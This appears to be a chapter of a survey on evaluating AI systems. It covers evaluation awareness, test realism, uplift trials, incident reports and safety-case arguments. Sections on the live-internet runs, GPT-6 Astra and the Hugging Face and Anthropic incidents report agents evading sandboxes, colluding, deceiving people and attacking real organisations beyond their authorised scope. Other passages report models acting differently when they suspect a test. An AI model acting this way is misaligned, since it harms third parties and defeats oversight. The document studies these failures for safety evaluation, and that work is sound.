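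Asking a model whether it is being tested can give a very different result from counting how often it mentions a test unprompted. In the tests for reward hacking, which check whether a model will exploit flaws in the scoring, GPT-5.2 detected every test when asked but mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of its reasoning. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, or recognise one when asked but never consider the question while working. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore treat unprompted mentions as a lower limit on awareness and prompted detection as probably close to an upper limit. For the reward-hacking tests, those limits are 1.2% and 100%, so an evaluator learns very little about how often the model had a test in mind.

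### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Suppose a system takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 99.5% of tests and 5% of real tasks, it will take the shortcut in 0.05% of tests and 9.5% of real tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no shortcuts. In that case, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.3%, about a thirtieth of the true rate in deployment.

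Real models are unlikely to change their behaviour so completely, but some do change it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

It is hard to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Models often behave better when they mention being tested, but this correlation could be misleading, because a crude scenario may both look like a test and contain a request that the model would refuse anyway. Researchers can get better evidence by changing what a model writes about being in a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

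*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises three studies with mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff wrote the beginning of open-weight models' reasoning and found that mentioning a test there had little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In a 2025 study, Schoen and others found that reasoning about being in an evaluation made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may have come from the models recognising the tests.

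These results can all be true, since the studies used different models and looked at different behaviour. But they mean an evaluator can't apply one standard correction for awareness, or assume there is no effect because a model's reasoning never mentions a test. In an experiment described in the same paper, models fine-tuned on made-up documents about how evaluations work got safer scores without verbalising any awareness.

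Making a test more realistic can reduce the misbehaviour it measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents by Lindner and others, in which measured sabotage fell to almost zero in more realistic environments with fewer nudges to misbehave. The original tests had apparently provoked much of the sabotage they recorded.

An evaluator could leave the test unchanged and steer the model, altering its internal signals so that it behaves as if it were in deployment. Steering often failed in the experiments on password-locked models, which is a reason for caution. The evaluator would need to check that steering had stopped the model from treating the situation as a possible test and had changed nothing else.

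### Making simulated tests more realistic

Most recent work tries to give the model fewer reasons to suspect a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario for the model under test, writes the user's messages, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls.

The first technique, critique refinement, uses more computing power on each of the auditor's moves. In the main version, the auditor drafts four possible moves. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy then compares the results in pairs to pick the most realistic one.

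To measure realism, the researchers showed the model a test transcript and a real one and asked it which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is the share of these pairs in which it chose the test. A rate of 50% would mean that the model could not tell them apart. The researchers used 149 scenarios:

| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
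| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Critique refinement helped, but all four models still recognised most of the tests. The extra computing power alone did not explain the gain. When the researchers spent a similar amount on longer tests with many branches, the most realistic branch won only 18% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. The longer tests did uncover more misbehaviour, so they may suit an evaluator who wants to find as many problems as possible and isn't worried that the model is behaving differently because it recognises the test.

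The second technique changes the software around the model. DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness) runs the model inside a real programming product, such as Claude Code or Codex, and intercepts the messages going in and out, so the model has the same system prompt and tools as it would in deployment. In programming scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to rule out chance. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

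An unusual task can reveal that a session is a test even when the software is perfect. To separate the effects of the task and the software, the researchers started tests with the first message from each of 50 real programming sessions and compared each test with the original session. Neither technique alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so an ordinary task was not enough to make the simulated environment convincing.

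Greater realism also changed what the models did. Measured misbehaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. These changes can't be attributed to awareness alone, because the refined scenarios also contained different requests. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, after discovering wrongdoing and being bluntly told to ignore it. That situation rarely arose in the refined tests. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when they were stated openly in the ordinary tests, but went along with some when they were hidden in routine work in the refined tests.

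The auditor followed its original instructions less closely as the tests became more realistic, especially with GPT-5.5, so an evaluator interested in one particular dangerous situation might end up with a convincing test of something else. The method also lets a copy of the tested model help design the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that models exploited this, but they did not investigate it.

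### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators who have records of real use can avoid inventing scenarios. Williams and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after the new model's release, and later compared the forecast with the rate in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

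Across three of those releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecaster could also achieve a high correlation by assuming that the new model would behave exactly like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate overall.

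The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. It was more accurate than the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which come from conversations that caused trouble for earlier models. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least the same factor, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the usual prompts did so seven times.

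The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the main problem was the simulation software rather than the users' messages. They calculate that if the software had matched real deployment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

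Tools are harder to reproduce than messages. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls that change files or contact other services, and it would be reckless to let an unreleased model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in records of OpenAI employees' programming work. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

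The forecasts cover only one particular deployment, because the ChatGPT data excluded business accounts, Codex, customers who use the model through their own software, and any conversation with an attached file. Past conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Testing for rare dangers therefore still requires invented scenarios, even though models recognise these as tests more easily.

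Few outsiders have access to a developer's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for an outside auditor to tell common problems from rare ones.

### The 122 runs with live internet access

Some of the clearest evidence about consequences comes from a test that accidentally had real consequences. In July 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity.

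In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of a general rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and the runs affected each other. An agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also used something in that run that another developer's agent had left online. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent,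 their combined rate could be as high as about 7% by the 3/n rule.

The conditions encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. But some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour.

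AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how much of the situation they thought was fictional. An agent may treat real people differently if it thinks they are characters in an exercise, but the people it contacts are at risk whether or not it thinks so.

The runs show that these models would sometimes attempt such attacks, but not that the attacks would work, since the serious ones failed. The results apply to agents with difficult goals, open internet access, no filters and no live monitoring. AISI says the public cannot get the models in this form, but a developer's own researchers might run agents in similar conditions, and AISI mentions internal research as a setting where such harm could arise.

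### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes later tests for the same kind of behaviour, run before the model's release. Petri simulated everything outside the model, so the tests put no one at risk. AISI again switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, this time to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

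GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

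Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company whose staff answer such requests might see fewer attacks. AISI's test is closer to a company that leaves agents running overnight with a similar automatic reply.

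The attacks counted as "completed" were also completed only in a simulation. A language model simulated the outside world, including the people who might have stopped an attack. In July, a real maintainer did stop one. The 29.2% is therefore better evidence of how often Astra will carry such an attack through in a permissive setting than of how often it would succeed against real people.

Help Net Security reports that AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. If Astra recognised the simulation, it might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because agents had already done so in earlier incidents.

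The figure does not apply to Astra as OpenAI released it, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block these actions. If the safeguards stopped 95% of the attacks and changed nothing else, Astra would complete one in about 1.5% of such runs. AISI's results do not show the real percentage. The runs were also all cybersecurity exercises, so even the lower figure would be of little use for predicting what Astra does when someone uses it to write letters.

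OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results may be correct, since a model can respect the limits in one set of exercises and ignore them in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A buyer should therefore not treat either test's result as a general measure of how well Astra respects limits.

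### Success without defenders

A later AISI test measured ability rather than propensity, because the models were told to carry out the attack. The target, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is above 78%.

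The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards used in public deployment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, which would give real defenders some time to react.

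A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without breaking in from outside. The result therefore applies to an attacker who has an unrestricted model and a foothold in a small, unmonitored network. Mathur reports that AISI will test the next version from starting points outside and inside the network, which should show how much the internal access mattered.

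## Trials with users, usage records and incidents

On AISI's simulated networks, the models worked alone. Most deployed systems work with people, who choose what to ask, judge the answers and often carry out the physical steps themselves. An evaluator of such a system may need to know its *uplift*, meaning how much more people achieve with the system than without it:

uplift = success rate with the system / success rate without it

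An uplift of 1 means that the system makes no difference. Uplift depends on the user as well as on the system's ability. A model that could design a bridge alone gives little uplift to an engineer who could do the same. A model that gets a third of its answers wrong may help a specialist who notices the mistakes but mislead a beginner who doesn't. The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare similar people with and without the system. Assigning people to the two groups at random makes the groups similar, apart from chance differences.

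### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

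The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without the models (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal, so the result does not show that models hinder novices.

The trial doesn't show that models are useless to them either. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

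The group with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

To use more of this evidence, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% chance that access to language models helps at all, and little chance that it more than triples the success rate. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than one planned in advance. A safety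 assessor should look at the upper end of the interval. An uplift of 2.62 is not trivial, since it would raise a success rate of 6.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the language models helped so little, even though models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. First, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Second, the participants may have used the models badly. For example, four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

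Some of the failures came from the models, which often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents in the DNA task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but their requests were correct about as often. An evaluator could tell whether a failure came from the model or the novice by having an expert put the novice's problem to the same model. If the expert gets the right answer, the model had the ability and the novice failed to elicit it.

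It is uncertain how far the result carries over to other settings, because some conditions of the trial may have made success easier than it would be elsewhere and others may have made it harder. The models had no safety classifiers, so the public versions might have helped less. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. But they could not study at home or ask a person for help, as a real novice could. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Participants got GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. The trial is good evidence about lightly trained people using the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about anyone using a later model.

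### Programmers who expected to be faster

An earlier trial by METR tested people at the other end of the range of experience. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The researchers then estimated

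S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The programmers were free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had always judged this correctly, permission to use it should hardly have slowed them down. The 19% slowdown therefore reflects their judgement about when to use the tools as well as the tools' abilities. Surveys can also mislead, since these experienced programmers still believed after finishing the work that the AI had sped them up.

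Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it, many of them specific to this setting. They do not conclude that the tools were useless in other settings or that later tools would slow the same people down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

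| Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates have shifted towards AI saving time, though both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

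### Who and what drops out of a trial

The weakness comes from how participants and tasks were selected. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and they probably included the people who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which likely made recruitment harder. Of the programmers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

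Developers had already held back tasks to some extent in METR's first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant explains that they held back important or daunting tasks for fear that the tasks would be assigned "no AI", and large, open-ended tasks because they were hard to specify.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and halves the time for the other three, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If the programmer submits only the seven to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will show no saving.

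Randomisation cannot correct this, because the programmer makes the choice before the coin flip. The trial fairly measures the effect of AI on the tasks that people submitted, but not on all their work. Tasks abandoned after the coin flip cause a different problem. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low, and the trial would underestimate how much time AI saved.

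Time had also become harder to measure, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so comparing hours alone misses part of the effect.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much selection could have lowered the measured speedup. The overall speedup in the data is about 6%. Under assumptions chosen to favour large speedups among the missing people and tasks, the estimate rises to about 20%. The author does not offer 20% as a best guess, and different assumptions would give a different figure.

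METR is considering other designs, each with drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter experiments might attract people who now stay away. Fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing what to submit, but would be less like the participants' own work. METR could instead assign each person to use AI for all tasks or for none. Participants would then hold back fewer individual tasks, but the design would drive away even more people who dislike working without AI.

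### What people delegate

Usage records include many people who would never join such a trial. In a report on a survey of AI users, METR (2026) describes observational evidence from deployment as very large, fairly cheap and wide-ranging, but prone to selection effects and hard to reason about. People choose what to give a system, so a high success rate in the records may only mean that they give it tasks it does well. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, all from people who had decided it was worth using for the job.

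Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic says its usage records are not directly comparable with METR's time horizons. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take people that long. Anthropic's records measure how long the model works, so a five-hour task that it finished in ten minutes would count as ten minutes.

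Anthropic believes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that something besides ability was changing, such as users' trust. However, a jump could also be hard to see if users switched to each new model gradually. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Improvements in the model could explain both trends. An overhang is plausible, but these records do not show how large it is.

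Usage records show that the same product works more independently for some people than for others. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems.

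OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on tasks from the company's researchers generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded those that were uncertain.

It is hard to tell from this how often the agents could have succeeded alone. Suppose that 60 of 100 such tasks succeed, 33 of them after an intervention. The agents completed 27 without help, so their unaided success rate on those tasks would have been at least 27%. If every intervention was unnecessary and none caused a failure, the rate would have been 60%. To narrow the range, someone would have to let a random sample of tasks run without intervention.

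In the same post, OpenAI announces that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI does not claim that agents now do several days' research alone.

### Why people delegate less than a system can do

One reason is that both users and the model can be cautious. Claude Code's default settings require approval for every action, and a new user has little reason to change them before seeing how the system behaves. According to Anthropic, Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation.

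In 12% of cases, Claude stopped to ask for credentials or other access. These stops show what access the system had been given and are not evidence about its skill.

People's reasons for interrupting are more mixed. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, possibly because the model had made a mistake or had not been given enough information. In 7% they already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

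Cost matters even when a system is skilled and has all the access it needs. Let t be the time a person needs for a task, p the probability that the system does it correctly, and c the time it takes to check the result. If the person redoes every failed task, delegating takes c + (1 − p)t on average, so it saves time only when

c < p × t

A system might get a one-hour task right 80% of the time, with a person checking every result and redoing the failures. If checking takes 20 minutes, delegating takes 32 minutes on average. If checking takes 50 minutes, delegating takes 62, so a sensible person would do the task without the system, even though its ability is the same. Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to test, while checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Low use in those fields could therefore reflect the effort of checking as much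 as any lack of ability.

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A small company might spend far less, even if agents could do more with a larger budget.

Heavy use of an AI system does not prove that it can do the job. In METR's first trial, people kept using tools that were slowing them down, and anyone who looked only at the usage records would have judged the tools a success.

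### Incidents as case reports

An incident proves that something can happen under the conditions in which it occurred. Estimating how often it happens also requires a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. An incident can also show which earlier judgement was mistaken, whether about the system's skill, its tendencies or its affordances.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the last question requires new experiments, because the record of an incident covers only the circumstances that occurred.

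### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

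OpenAI's clearest mistake concerned affordances, because it treated internet access as absent when the agents could reach it. The company had intended them to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More testing would not have helped much if the results never reached the people making the decision.

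OpenAI also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A judgement based on single agents would therefore have underestimated their skill. The agents' attempts were also not independent, because each agent could build on what the others had discovered.

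The agents' tendencies mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents rarely gave up on them, and some joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably out of bounds. A test with only solvable tasks might never have revealed this persistence.

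The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many already had a passing answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The difference is important for predicting such behaviour, because an agent that only wants answers should stop once it has them, and many of these agents kept going.

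About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of those (58%) joined the attack. This percentage can't be used as the probability that an agent would attack a company if left to itself, because the agents recruited and instructed one another and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents that joined was a few percent at most, but that figure can't be used this way either. The 700 decisions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. Estimating how often a series of tests like this one would lead to an attack requires knowing how many comparable series ended without one.

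The independent findings also have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

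Anthropic was also wrong about its models' affordances. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Claude had internet access from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to obtain it, so someone could have found the error by checking the connection before the tests began.

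The incidents give little reason to revise any judgement of the models' skill, because the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities.

What they show about tendencies is harder to interpret, because the models began with a false belief. This was evaluation awareness in reverse: the models mistook real organisations for part of a test and attacked them. Once there were signs that the targets were real, the three models reacted differently:

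- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and did not stop on that account in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious software would be a real attack if the internet was real, and then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the software.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

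Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the comparison was not controlled. Each model had a different scenario, and the one that stopped did so in a single run, which is compatible with almost any rate of stopping.

Anthropic also regards the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That reasonably describes how they began, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after it no longer held its false belief. Anthropic explains that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but its detailed account includes this reasoning for only two of the four runs.

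Unlike most incident reports, this one includes a count of runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is not the chance that Claude would attack a real organisation in the same conditions, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and few of those would have had all the features that led to trouble. In the scenario with Opus 4.7, for example, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Anthropic does not say how many times it ran that scenario with the connection open. The model attacked the real company every time if there were four such runs, but only 1% of the time if there were 400.

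The incidents also do not show how often the public versions of the models would do this, because the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, which may well be true, but these runs did not test it.

The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found the incidents only when it searched for them in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them. A developer with no reported incidents may therefore have had none, or may not have searched its records.

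## How developers and regulators decide from the evidence

Usage records and incident reports come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a new model. Until recently, most developers justified a release by arguing, sometimes only implicitly, that the model was not capable enough to cause serious harm. This inability argument has become harder to make for the most capable models. Developers now rely more on safeguards and on evidence about how a model tends to behave, which support different claims about what a system "can" do.

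### How an inability argument works

An inability argument is a kind of safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument:

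- *Inability*: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: the system could not cause one given the control measures around it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause substantial harm but behaves well.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers say that the system is safe.

An inability argument has to hold even without safeguards, so it concerns the underlying model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the system could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". As in the philosophers' conditional analysis, the argument depends on what would happen if the system tried, so a refusal does not prove inability. A control argument concerns the contextual and reachable capabilities of a particular system, and a trustworthiness argument concerns its propensities.

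Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. It has roughly six steps:

1. Name the harm and who might cause it. In their example, a technical person with no expertise in security uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure.
2. Identify the actions the harm requires, in this case finding a weakness in the software and exploiting it.
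3. Choose proxy tasks and a danger level. The tasks are exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text on a target computer. The danger level is the point at which the non-expert, with the model's help, performs as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
4. Test the model, and argue that elicitation was sufficient.
5. Set the danger level low enough to leave a margin for better methods that the evaluators missed.
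6. State what would reopen the case, who would revise it, and how the developer would take the system offline in an emergency.

In step 1, Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the "easiest" ways of causing harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. But a model that gives novices no uplift might still help an expert who can spot its mistakes, so a developer worried about both groups has to test how much the model helps each.

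Step 3 requires knowing how well a non-expert and an apprentice do with only an internet search, which is expensive to measure. Evaluators may also be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly, since a low score allows the release to go ahead. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

For step 4, the most demanding standard is to keep improving the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings little gain. Less effort is enough if the attacker in step 1 is unsophisticated. A state might train the model on a private collection of software weaknesses that evaluators cannot match. The margin in step 5 is supposed to cover this gap, but the template gives no way to calculate its size.

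Step 6 matters most for new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch these, but they acknowledge that harm may happen before anyone can respond and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The template treats each claim as true once the evidence supports it, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions should assign probabilities instead. If an argument depends on six claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If one claim were false, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show it.

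### Why inability has become harder to argue

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the first models it released under the current version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI concluded that neither was capable enough to reach the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It can no longer conclude this about its best models in cybersecurity.

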